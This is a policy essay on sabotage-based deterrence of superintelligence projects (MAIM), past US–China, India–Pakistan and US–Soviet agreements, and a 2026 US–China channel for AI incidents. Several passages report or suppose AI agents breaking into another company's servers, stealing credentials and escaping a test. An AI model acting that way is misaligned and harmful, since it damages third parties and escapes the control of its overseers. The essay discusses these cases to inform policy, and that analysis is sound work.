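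States would also have to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them. Delaney says that people who favour MAIM should oppose SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. This is awkward because *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading), as Mazarr notes, and weak security can help terrorists and criminals as well as foreign governments. A developer could aim to keep out criminals but not major states, though that balance would be hard to maintain as AI makes weaker attackers more capable.

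### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM relies on deterrence by denial, which means convincing a rival that its project will fail. The attack comes before the rival has done any harm and is meant to stop it from ever succeeding. Nuclear deterrence relies instead on the threat of punishment, because a state that launches its missiles can expect a devastating reply, even though the reply will not undo the damage.

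Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. Neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, because enough weapons would survive to destroy the attacker, so waiting was fairly safe. Under MAIM, waiting is dangerous because a rival's project may soon become too powerful to stop.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. The forbidden act is clear, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who is responsible. The victim's weapons will survive the attack, and its reply will almost certainly get through. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI fails or may fail each condition.

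The defenders reply that a threat to prevent something should not have to meet the conditions for a threat to punish it. This is a good answer on one point, because a state that intends to attack first does not need weapons that can survive an attack. But it still needs to know what it is trying to prevent, see it in time and have a good chance of stopping it. The threatened state also has to believe that its rival would attack, or the threat will not influence its decisions.

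Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That is a closer parallel than the Cold War, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Under MAIM, China and the United States would each threaten a country that could destroy its cities.

### Whether rivals would see the danger in time

A state has to judge from a distance how close a rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's critique *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways to get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was only a national cloud-computing project. Or it might miss a new kind of model architecture and do nothing until China was too far ahead to stop.

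Spies and satellites can find chips and data centres much more easily than they can find better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and equipment than leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. R1 did not give China anything like world dominance, so it is only a partial test of the problem, but it suggests that counting chips can be a misleading way to judge a rival's progress.

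Arnold sees further difficulties in the speed of AI progress and the number of AI laboratories. Spying on these laboratories may increase tension, because a government cannot easily tell whether an intruder came to measure its progress or to steal its work. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to publish false information that made its AI look less capable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. The first point is only partly convincing. Governments may misread one another without MAIM, but the mistake is more dangerous if they have promised to attack based on what they believe a rival is doing.

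The second point depends on noticing the recursion when it starts. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, even though it had all the records. A foreign intelligence service would normally know less about a developer's systems than the developer itself.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to persuade states to allow them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to obtain them. The state could avoid this problem by threatening to attack targets it can already see, such as all large data centres or targets outside AI, but that would be much more aggressive than threatening only dangerous projects.

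### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is a huge number of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI thinks this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. By then the rival might be close to a decisive weapon, and an attacker would have little time to try milder measures first.

The line is also blurred. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that the early stages of this process may already be visible in the use of AI coding agents to build AI. If a developer handed another two per cent of its research to AI systems each month, people would have no part in the research after about four years, but a rival would find it hard to justify an attack over any single increase. Strategists call this salami slicing, and MIRI raises it as an objection, as do Wildeford and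 Delaney.

A government cannot avoid the problem by watching only for dangerous abilities, because a model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too. Even the developer may not know how good a model will be until training finishes, and later work can add abilities that nobody foresaw.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work even if rivals don't know exactly what would trigger a response. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber-attack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

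These examples support a narrower conclusion than the defenders want. Everyone would soon know if the power grid went down or an aircraft crossed a border, even if they were unsure what the response would be. But a recursion might begin inside a company without any outsider knowing. Uncertainty about the response can deter a state, but when it is unclear whether anyone has crossed the line, each side can more easily deceive itself.

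MIRI would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a frontier model. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than research methods. However, an earlier threshold would restrict useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and states would be threatening to attack the kind of facility that both sides already have. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could eventually support earlier limits.

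### What a delay is worth

Sabotage may only slow a project down. A developer can restore a saved copy of its model, move the work to another data centre, or rebuild a damaged one. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, including ones based on *AI 2027*, American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other but keep developing AI at a slower pace. The MIRI writer had not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped the work.

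*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, makes a related objection. A state threatened with sabotage has little to gain by giving up its AI project, because carrying on leaves it a chance of escaping attack and keeping the project.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose racing costs 10 and produces a benefit of 100 if nobody interferes, giving up is worth nothing, and a slower project that rivals would tolerate is worth 50 after costs. The table gives the chance of attack above which a state would do better not to race.

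| Effect of an attack on the racing project | If the alternative is giving up | If the alternative is a slower project |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys it | 90% | 40% |
| Halves its benefit | Racing always pays | 80% |
| Destroys it and causes a further loss of 50 elsewhere | 60% | About 27% |

If an attack only halves the benefit, a state that would otherwise have to give up will race even if it is certain to be attacked. The threat becomes stronger if the attack also damages something else the state values. MIRI therefore expects a state that cannot reliably stop its rival's project to start threatening wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

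The column for a slower project supports MAIM's defenders. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to threaten only especially dangerous methods, above all recursion, and leave safer ones alone. A rival then has a worthwhile alternative, and even a fairly unreliable threat may be enough to make it switch. But it would have little reason to slow down if it expected the saboteur to attack the slower project anyway or to race ahead in the meantime.

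Hendrycks and Khoja also think MAIM can help when a state refuses to slow down. The state has to spend money and effort protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it ignores repeated warnings and heavily fortifies its data centres, its rivals learn something about its intentions. But a company may also improve its security because criminals have stolen from it, and the recent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic might encourage such improvements. From outside, these could look much like preparation for a bid for dominance.

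### When better security leaves only missiles

Hacking and covert sabotage may stop working as AI projects become better protected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a leading project could set large numbers of AIs to finding and fixing weaknesses in its own software. Better surveillance could make it harder to recruit or hide a saboteur. Cyber-attacks have also rarely had much effect, even in wars between countries that are good at them. Without hacking or covert sabotage, a state that wanted to maintain its threat would have to rely on missiles.

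Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced model at a particular data centre. The rival has begun to hide its work, so the government cannot check. It fires missiles at the site to carry out its threat, and risks a nuclear war over an ordinary data centre.

The proposal's defenders answer that states should agree not to hide or harden their projects. This might work if inspections gave the states confidence in one another. Otherwise each state has a strong reason to cheat, because the first to protect its project could keep working on it and still disrupt its rival's.

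Missiles would not solve the attacker's problem either. According to Mazarr's summary of the RAND commentary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how concentrated frontier development is. Both points may be right. A few strikes could interrupt one training run, but a lasting delay would require hitting the other data centres where the developer could move its work.

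According to Delaney, China also apparently has no way to let Americans know that the long-range missiles it fires at the United States carry no nuclear warheads. American leaders would have to decide how to respond before the missiles landed. Moving data centres away from cities would not remove this danger.

A state could try blocking the supply of chips instead. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a blockade of the island would slow new projects without a strike on the American or Chinese mainland. But it would also affect every other country that buys those chips, and the two powers already risk war there. A blockade would not disable chips a developer already has, so it would be a poor way to stop a recursion that had begun.

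### War, or a faster race

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare to attack American AI. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyber-attack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance, which could take years to arrive or never happen, to the immediate risk of nuclear war. If American leaders also believed that China would not attack, they would ignore its threat of sabotage.

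Leaders may instead take the threat seriously and become too quick to act. Each government may expect the other to attack it once it looks close to superintelligence, and so decide to attack first. The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM could also speed up the race, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to reach superintelligence before its rivals strike, when it might be able to prevent the attack.

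Hendrycks and Khoja say their critics mistake self-defence for aggression. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance has already threatened everyone else, and sabotage is a proportionate way to preserve a balance of power. They expect opinion to change as leaders grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. This argument may persuade the attacker's own public and allies, but it is less likely to persuade the victim, which will probably describe its project as research into medicine, business and national defence, and may well believe that description.

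Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether states would fight a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues cite a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and leaders might do so again if they could see that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. The risk of war may therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly.

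An unrestrained race could also lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether racing or deterrence carries the greater nuclear risk. This uncertainty weakens both the case for MAIM as a settled policy and any objection based only on the wars MAIM might cause.

### Who would strike, and when

Delaney notes that Russia may have a stronger motive than China to attack an American AI project. Most of the debate assumes the attacker would be China, because the United States is ahead. But China can hope to keep up by building or stealing good models, while Russia cannot compete without attacking its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove the threat from such countries.

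A state that can steal its rival's best model has less need to destroy it. The defender who replied below Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that theft could count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two sides. But theft does not remove the danger of losing control of AI. China might also lack the chips to make full use of a stolen model. If so, theft would not close the gap, and sabotage would become more attractive again.

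Delaney thinks a Chinese attack is most plausible if the decisive phase of AI progress takes months or years. If progress is very fast, China may not notice until it is too late, and if it is slow, China can probably keep up and has no reason to attack. A war over Taiwan could also make an attack more likely at almost any stage, because the US and China would already be fighting and sabotaging a data centre would seem less drastic.

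Deterrence works on governments, but private companies make many of the decisions about American AI. A company may not know about a diplomatic warning, or may not believe it. Delaney expects the American government to take more control if China starts attacking. But by then the threat would have failed to prevent the first round of sabotage.

### What it would do to safety

A delay might give researchers time to learn how to make very powerful AI safe, but it might also lead to war or just give both sides more time to build weapons. Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM produces a long joint slowdown, or China does not attack and the United States races ahead alone. Anyone choosing between them has to judge how bad the war would be, how much safer the slowdown would make AI, and whether a world shared with China would be better or worse than one the United States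 dominated.

A calculation shows how these judgements interact. Suppose that an American race has a 50 per cent chance of ending safely, and that a slowdown would raise this to 70 per cent. If a nuclear war is as bad as unsafe AI, and a safe outcome is equally good with or without the slowdown, MAIM is worthwhile if its risk of war is below about 29 per cent. If the slowdown raises the chance of safety only to 55 per cent, the limit falls to about 9 per cent. If the race also carries a 10 per cent risk of war, these limits rise to about 36 and 18 per cent. These figures are invented too, but they show that MAIM is much easier to defend if safety research would make good use of the extra time.

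Deterrence could also make AI systems more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states would want systems that can watch rivals, counter them and win a conflict. Training AI for these purposes might encourage it to seek power. They add that states would train AI to favour the states' interests anyway, so it is unclear how much MAIM would add to this risk.

Sabotage might harm safety more directly. An attacker who corrupts a training run may damage the part that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, although poisoning experiments have not established how easily this could happen at a well-guarded company. A developer that has lost months to an attack may also cut its safety tests to make up the time.

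Any delay would probably be temporary, because algorithms and chips would keep improving and a developer might eventually not need a huge, visible data centre to build a dangerous model. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and present MAIM as a way to gain some years for states to develop more reliable checks on one another. Its value for safety therefore depends on what governments do with those years.

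### Relying on resilience instead

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence about the other and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Each would also disperse, hide and defend its data centres so that a first strike would achieve little. He also proposes protecting the rest of society, including power networks and other vital services.

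Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They also draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and want to deter conflict by making the AI sector more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, and much sooner in some fields than in others. No country would then have a single moment when it could seize control, and rivals would have time to adapt. If recursive self-improvement instead gave one state a huge advantage within months, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep, and securing data centres would mainly benefit that state.

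The two approaches would also be hard to combine. Mazarr sees hidden and fortified data centres as a way to calm both sides, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja see them as evidence that a state may be preparing to break out. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice while China expected it to follow MAIM, China could decide to attack before the United States finished the defences meant to make an attack pointless.

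## The 2015 US–China pledge against commercial hacking

Mazarr's alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the United States and China promising not to attack each other's projects. The two countries made a related promise on 25 September 2015, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to steal business secrets for its own industry. The number of Chinese break-ins detected by security companies fell sharply around that time. But the fall began more than a year before the pledge, so it is hard to say how much the pledge achieved.

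### What the two governments promised

In 2015, the United States and China pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the same text, so the two governments agreed at least on the wording.

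Under the pledge, a government may still hack a rival's ministries, or steal the plans of a fighter aircraft for its own air force, because neither is meant to help a company. The pledge also doesn't cover a firm that hacks a competitor on its own initiative, or a spy who carries documents out of a building. Because it covers only theft, it does not prohibit damaging a rival's computers.

These gaps matter for AI because a leading model has both military and commercial uses. A state that stole one could claim to be studying a military threat, and the victim would have to show that the theft was meant to help the state's own industry. The pledge would be even harder to apply to the distillation campaigns that American agencies described in 2026, because the agencies said only that the Chinese government probably knew about them.

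The Chinese list also says, more broadly, that states and companies should not use illegal methods to exploit technology for commercial gain. This line would cover more of today's disputes, but "should not" is weaker than "will not", and the line does not specify which methods are illegal.

In the White House's *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015* (2015), Obama said that his government did not hack for commercial gain, so by its own account the United States gave up nothing in the pledge. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China. Obama accepted this and asked only that Beijing not sponsor such hacking and that it help enforce the law. This was reasonable, but it also let China answer any accusation by saying that the hackers had acted without its sponsorship.

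The two governments promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, to hold ministerial talks twice a year, and to set up a hotline for disputes over those requests. The agreement did not provide for inspections or specify a penalty for violations.

### The pressure that came first

China agreed after two and a half years of growing American pressure. *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019), a memo to the Senate by a trade specialist at the Congressional Research Service, describes how that pressure built. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant linked break-ins at 141 firms to a unit of the Chinese army. Obama raised the problem with Xi that June, but by then Edward Snowden had begun leaking details of American spying, which weakened the complaint.

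In May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five Chinese army officers with hacking five American companies and a trade union. These were the first such charges the US government had brought against officials of another state. China was never likely to hand the officers over, but the charges showed that American investigators could name individuals. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on hackers and organisations involved in hacking.

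By September, newspapers were reporting that the United States might sanction Chinese companies before Xi's state visit. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. China sent a senior delegation to Washington for four days of talks. Morrison notes that analysts thought sanctions just before the visit would have made Xi cancel it. China therefore had an immediate reason to agree, and the United States could still impose the sanctions later. Obama said the question was now whether "words" would be "followed by actions".

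### How far the hacking fell

The best-known evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the American security company that had acquired Mandiant. It covers 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, these groups broke into 262 networks, 182 of them belonging to American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports over 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

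Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. FireEye was more cautious because its figures began to fall in mid-2014, before the pledge. They dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged that second drop to avoid embarrassment.

FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. But it could see only its customers' networks and the break-ins it investigated. It also counted intrusions active in each month, so one that lasted a year would appear in twelve monthly totals. If companies became quicker at finding and removing intruders, the monthly figures would fall even if hackers broke in as often as before.

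The number of break-ins also doesn't measure how much the hackers stole. Suppose each careless intrusion has a 2 per cent chance of taking something important, and each careful one has a 28 per cent chance. Seventy careless intrusions and five careful ones would then produce the same expected number of serious thefts, 1.4. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused". For an AI developer, one theft of its best model would matter more than dozens of minor intrusions.

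Some of the hacking that might have broken the pledge continued after it was made. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group had access to an American technology company's systems from August 2015 to March 2016 and collected files on navigation software, which can guide missiles or improve a commercial product. FireEye says it is hard to tell military from commercial espionage without knowing how the thieves used the data.

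In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, concluded that China was conducting and supporting theft from American companies' networks. The finding came from an investigation into whether to take trade measures against China, so it was part of an argument for penalties. Five months later, an American intelligence official said that Chinese activity continued, but at volumes "significantly lower" than before the pledge. Both statements could be true, because China could have stolen less often while still breaking its promise.

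Other American figures from 2018 are weak evidence of whether the pledge worked. The security company CrowdStrike called China the most active state behind hacking in the first half of that year, but this compares China with other countries rather than with its own earlier activity. A Justice Department official said China was linked to more than 90 per cent of the department's economic-espionage cases from 2011 to 2018, but that period includes years before the pledge, and economic espionage does not have to involve hacking. Morrison points out that the US government had published no statistics on hacking for trade secrets, which makes it difficult to judge the pledge's effect.

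### Why it fell

The decline began before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused it. American pressure fits the timing better, since the figures started to fall around the time the United States charged the five officers. FireEye thinks the charges and the threat of sanctions may have led Beijing to reconsider, even though many Americans had doubted they would have any effect.

Xi was also taking closer control of Chinese hacking for reasons of his own. From 2012 he cracked down on people in the government and the army who used state resources for their own ends, which may have stopped some army hackers from hacking for profit on the side. In early 2014 he took charge of a new central body for internet security. The largest change came at the end of December 2015, when cyber operations were given the same standing as the other branches of the armed forces. That was too late to have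 started the decline, though it might have helped to prolong it.

The remaining possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. After researchers exposed one group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group replaced it with software that included ways to avoid detection. But FireEye found no coordinated change across the groups. One group kept using the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another stopped attacking American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan. Such moves can explain only part of the decline, because it was measured across the United States and 25 other countries combined.

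American pressure and Chinese reforms probably both mattered, and better concealment makes the fall in hacking look larger than it was. The pledge may have helped keep hacking down after 2015 by giving Chinese officials a reason to restrain hackers they already wanted to control. It also gave victims an agreed standard to appeal to, and the G20 group of large economies adopted nearly the same wording that November. The pledge's achievement was modest and depended on China being ready to change.

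### Two agreements that protect things instead of secrets

India and Pakistan made a more durable promise in 1988. Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and a large Indian military exercise in 1986 made Pakistan fear an attack on its nuclear site at Kahuta. The *Agreement on the Prohibition of Attack Against Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (FAS, 1988) commits each country to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. It also forbids encouraging such an action or taking part in one indirectly. The wording isn't limited to bombs, so a covert attack like Stuxnet would seem to break the agreement too. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* says the agreement goes further, in a sense, than the protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which restrict attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations.

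Each year on 1 January, India and Pakistan exchange lists of the nuclear installations that their agreement protects. The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to Indian Defense News' *India, Pakistan Exchange List of Nuclear Installations* (2026). The exchanges have continued through the Kargil conflict of 1999, several later crises, and four days of fighting in May 2025.

This record does not prove that the agreement prevented an attack. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and a damaged reactor could spread radiation across their border, so they might have left these sites alone anyway. During the 2025 fighting, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases "that are likely to have nuclear-related roles", according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).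 The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they included any of those bases. But the two governments exchanged lists again less than eight months later, which suggests both still wanted the agreement.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", meaning the satellites, radars and similar equipment used to check compliance. Each also promised not to deliberately hide its weapons from those checks. Later arms-control treaties repeated these promises. In effect, the two rivals agreed to tolerate some spying because each was safer when the other could count its missiles.

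The rule against interference caused less trouble than the rule against concealment. During the 1970s, the Soviet Union encrypted some of the signals its missiles sent back during tests. American officials saw this as hiding evidence, but militaries also have ordinary reasons for secrecy. Like the 2015 pledge, the rule against concealment depended on the purpose of an act, which the two sides could dispute for years.

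The treaty also set up a joint commission that could discuss unintended interference. This was sensible because an innocent event can look like an attack. In 1975 American satellites picked up intense infrared light from the Soviet Union, and some people suspected that the Soviets were trying to blind the satellites with lasers. The US government concluded that the light came from fires along broken gas pipelines.

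### Why attacks on listed sites are easier to ban

A government knows immediately when its reactor has been bombed, and usually knows who did it. Copied files are much harder to notice and trace, so the penalty for stealing them has to be larger to deter the thief. FireEye says its investigators never find a "smoking gun" and have to build a case from many small clues.

More people could break a ban on commercial hacking than a ban on open attacks. An air strike on a nuclear plant would normally need an order from the top of government. The Chinese hackers in FireEye's study included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the company doubted that the state directed them all equally. A leader who sincerely wanted to stop commercial hacking would have to control all of these people, many of whom could profit by continuing.

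The temptation to spy is also more constant. India and Pakistan would seriously consider bombing each other's reactors only in a grave crisis, whereas a company can benefit from a competitor's secrets at any time. States also regard spying as a normal part of self-defence and are unlikely to give it up completely, so an agreement has to separate forbidden spying from permitted spying. The only difference between the two may be the spy's intentions.

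However, covert sabotage of a listed site, such as occurred at Natanz, is more like spying than like an air strike. The India–Pakistan agreement has a good record against open attacks, but that is little evidence of whether either country would notice a covert one.

### What helped the agreements to last

| Agreement | What it protects | How a victim would notice a breach | What both sides gain | Likely penalty |
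|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China, 2015 | Business secrets, against hacking meant to help companies | It has to find the intrusion, trace it and show its purpose | Better relations, with less theft for one side and no sanctions for the other | Criminal charges and sanctions |
| India–Pakistan, 1988 | Nuclear installations, which each side lists | Immediately if the attack is open, perhaps never if it is covert | Neither has to fear a strike on its reactors | Retaliation, possibly war |
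| US–Soviet, 1972 | Satellites and other equipment for checking compliance | The equipment stops working properly | Each can check the other's weapons | Interference in return, or the end of the treaty |

All three agreements are narrow, and none tries to end the rivalry. The 2015 pledge covers only one kind of theft, but its scope is still unclear because it depends on intent, which outsiders can rarely see. A list of sites is much harder to argue about, although a government has to trust its rival with the list and may leave a secret site off it.

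India and Pakistan could damage each other's reactors, and the superpowers could damage each other's satellites, so each promise protected both sides. The 2015 pledge mainly benefited the United States, because American companies had far more secrets worth stealing than Chinese companies did. The threat of sanctions gave China a reason to accept it anyway. If Chinese companies now have more technology of their own to protect, China may value such a rule more than it did then.

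A penalty must also be one that the victim can credibly use and that the other side can avoid by behaving well. Sanctions met both conditions in September 2015, because they would hurt particular companies without risking a war, and China could put them off by agreeing to the pledge. By 2018 the United States had combined its complaint about hacking with others, including that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology, so China could no longer expect to escape punishment just by restraining its hackers. The two governments had also set up regular talks to deal with suspected hacking, and met in December 2015, twice in 2016 and again in October 2017. Morrison says that the trade dispute may then have led to the suspension of these talks.

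## The 2026 US–China channel for AI incidents, and what a pact against sabotage would need

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication line that each government could use to warn or question the other about an AI incident. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, the line would have been useful. But news reports of the agreement mention no promise by either government not to interfere with the other's AI projects.

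### What the two governments agreed

When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI. The previous official talks had taken place two years earlier (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (Stan, 2026) relays anonymous accounts that by September Washington's priority was to curb attacks by AI systems, while Beijing hoped to reopen the question of American controls on chip exports. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York and left chips out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

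Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit that week. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China-US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), is closely similar but refers to "SI", for "super intelligence". Trump prefers this name for AI in general, so the American wording does not limit the channel to the vastly superhuman systems that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

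Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, and officials still relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures, according to Reuters sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first rule would cover a drone's choice of a single target, but the second covers only the start of a major operation.

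VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The understanding would do little to prevent sabotage of AI projects, because a cyber-attack on a rival's laboratory would satisfy it as long as a person gave the order. It might rule out automatic retaliation, if the two governments count that as a military decision.

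Trump also said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

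The dispute over chips could still undo all this. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. China has let disputes interrupt crisis communications before. Elmgren and Koh say in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

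### How the channel might handle an intrusion

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test on a Friday night and break into a Chinese developer's servers. By Saturday morning the Chinese company has detected the break-in but does not know who is responsible. It reports the attack to the Chinese authorities, who have to decide whether to ask Washington about it.

The existing lines are too slow for AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh of IAPS say that calls on the Defense Telephone Link between the US and Chinese militaries need 48 hours' notice. OpenAI's agents had administrator-level access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end of a new channel with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and that the Chinese foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the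 country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily.

China's first message could give the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses it came from and what the intruder did. American officials would then ask the leading developers whether any of their systems were responsible. On Saturday the developers might not know yet, since OpenAI took a week to find out about its own agents. The procedure should therefore let officials reply that they are checking and say when they will next report. Otherwise they may feel pressed to issue a denial that turns out to be false.

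The companies could compare some evidence without handing it over. At Hugging Face, the agents were identified by the login details they had stolen. In this case, each company could turn every login key on its list into a hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the key but practically impossible to reverse. Officials would look only for matching codes. This is safe if the keys are long and random, but it would not hide a list of internet addresses. The older type of address, still common, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can quickly hash them all. A cryptographic method called private set intersection works better for such lists because it reveals only the entries that two lists share.

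If the codes pointed to an American developer, the developer could announce that it would shut down its agents at noon, and the victim could see whether the attack stopped then. If it did, that would be good evidence of where the attack came from, and the test would reveal nothing about the model. It would not prove that the attack was an accident, because a deliberate attacker could also stop at noon. The test might also fail if the agents had left programs running on other people's machines.

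Intent is harder to establish without revealing secrets, because the best evidence would be the agents' recorded reasoning. The victim might also not want to list the stolen files, since the list would describe its research. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude attribution and intelligence. That makes the channel easier to accept, but China would have to judge for itself whether the attack was deliberate. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue with a review after each incident, based partly on an existing agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. A review could examine the developer's intentions more calmly, but it would come too late to prevent hasty retaliation.

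The channel's usefulness also depends on which incidents qualify. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, because the agents were mainly looking for information, and a covertly spoiled training run almost certainly would not. Elmgren and Koh also want regular exchanges outside emergencies, which could cover smaller incidents that might still lead one side to suspect the other.

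### What companies would have to report first

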